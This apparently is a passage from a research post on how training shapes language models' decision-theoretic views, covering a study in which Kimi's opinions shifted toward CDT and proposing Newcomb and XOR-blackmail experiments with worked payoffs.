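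The researchers stress that they showed only that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and chose many details to make the effect easy to observe. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more realistic training with several agents, though there may be far more of that training. Developers might also find it easy to override the effect by training for the views they want.

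One reader who generally favours FDT objected that FDT should probably recommend defection in these games too. At the original payoffs, an agent that could set p for both copies would do best by cooperating, so the objection requires a looser link between the copies' choices. Several prompts suggest such a link by including a statement that the other copy's choice need not match the model's own. The reader still found the shift towards CDT unsurprising, because the case for defection is simplest under CDT and people generally associate the two. If that explains the shift, Kimi may have learned to associate the label "CDT" with defection without changing how it decides in unfamiliar problems.

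A control experiment could train Kimi on the same 32 stories but make the copies share their random draw, so that training rewards cooperation instead of defection. If Kimi's opinions still moved towards CDT, the cause would be the stories and not the reward for defecting.

As a remedy, the researchers also suggest training the model to choose the policy it would want every copy to follow, and then to carry it out. With the original payoffs, the model would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector received 4 points, the best policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time, and a model that cannot randomize reliably would drift towards defection again. Giving it an outside source of random numbers would help.

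### An experiment with an informative observation

Neither Kimi's training prompts nor the similarity study's basic game shows a model an observation that bears on a prediction of its response. Aryal and colleagues report that their planning agent also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, but those problems contain no such observation either. A few DTBench questions do, including versions of XOR blackmail, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. The DTBench team say in the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that they tentatively plan to measure updatelessness separately. This would mostly mean writing new questions, because relabelling the existing ones for FDT would add little.

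A search found no published experiments that train language models on problems with an informative observation. Such an experiment could train a model on transparent Newcomb and then test it on XOR blackmail. Smaller stakes would keep the returns from varying too much. For example, the boxes could hold 10 and 1, termites could cost 10 and occur half the time, and the blackmailer could ask for 1. The predictor would be right 90% of the time in both problems.

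| Problem | EDT's choice | Average return | Best policy's choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | Two-box | 2.0 | One-box | 9.1 |
| XOR blackmail, letter | Pay | −5.5 | Refuse | −5.0 |

With these numbers, the difference in XOR blackmail would reach twice its standard error after about 740 runs of each policy, compared with about 82,000 at the original stakes.

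The predictor should not run the model, because the model could then reasonably answer as though it might be the simulation. The experimenter could instead train a smaller model to predict the tested model's answers from the wording of each prompt, then measure the smaller model's accuracy and include the figure in the prompt.

Two copies of the model would then see the same prompts but earn different rewards. The first copy's reward would be the money from its own run, which on a full box is 10 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing. The second copy's reward would be the average return of a policy that always makes the same choice on a full box, which is 9.1 for one-boxing and 2.0 for two-boxing. Training should therefore teach the first copy to two-box on a full box and the second to one-box.

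The informative test is the blackmailer's letter, a problem on which neither copy has trained. The first copy has generalized as EDT would if it pays, and as CDT would if it refuses. If the second copy refuses, its behaviour fits the *ex ante* optimal policy. If it pays, it may have learned only to give up small sums whenever a predictor is involved.

Varying the predictor's accuracy would help to expose such a habit, because a model that has learned a fixed response will not change its answer when the recommended action changes. At 50% accuracy, all three standards recommend keeping the money in both problems. An EDT agent should start paying the blackmailer once accuracy exceeds 55%, whereas the best policy is always to refuse. With transparent boxes, the best policy changes from two-boxing to one-boxing on a full box at about 53%, while EDT recommends two-boxing throughout.

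The experimenter should also ask both copies which choice is rational, in prompts that offer no points. Kimi's opinions changed along with its behaviour, but it was trained on games where EDT and CDT can both recommend defecting. In this experiment, the first copy could two-box for reward and still call one-boxing rational, because it may have learned that view from its original training text.
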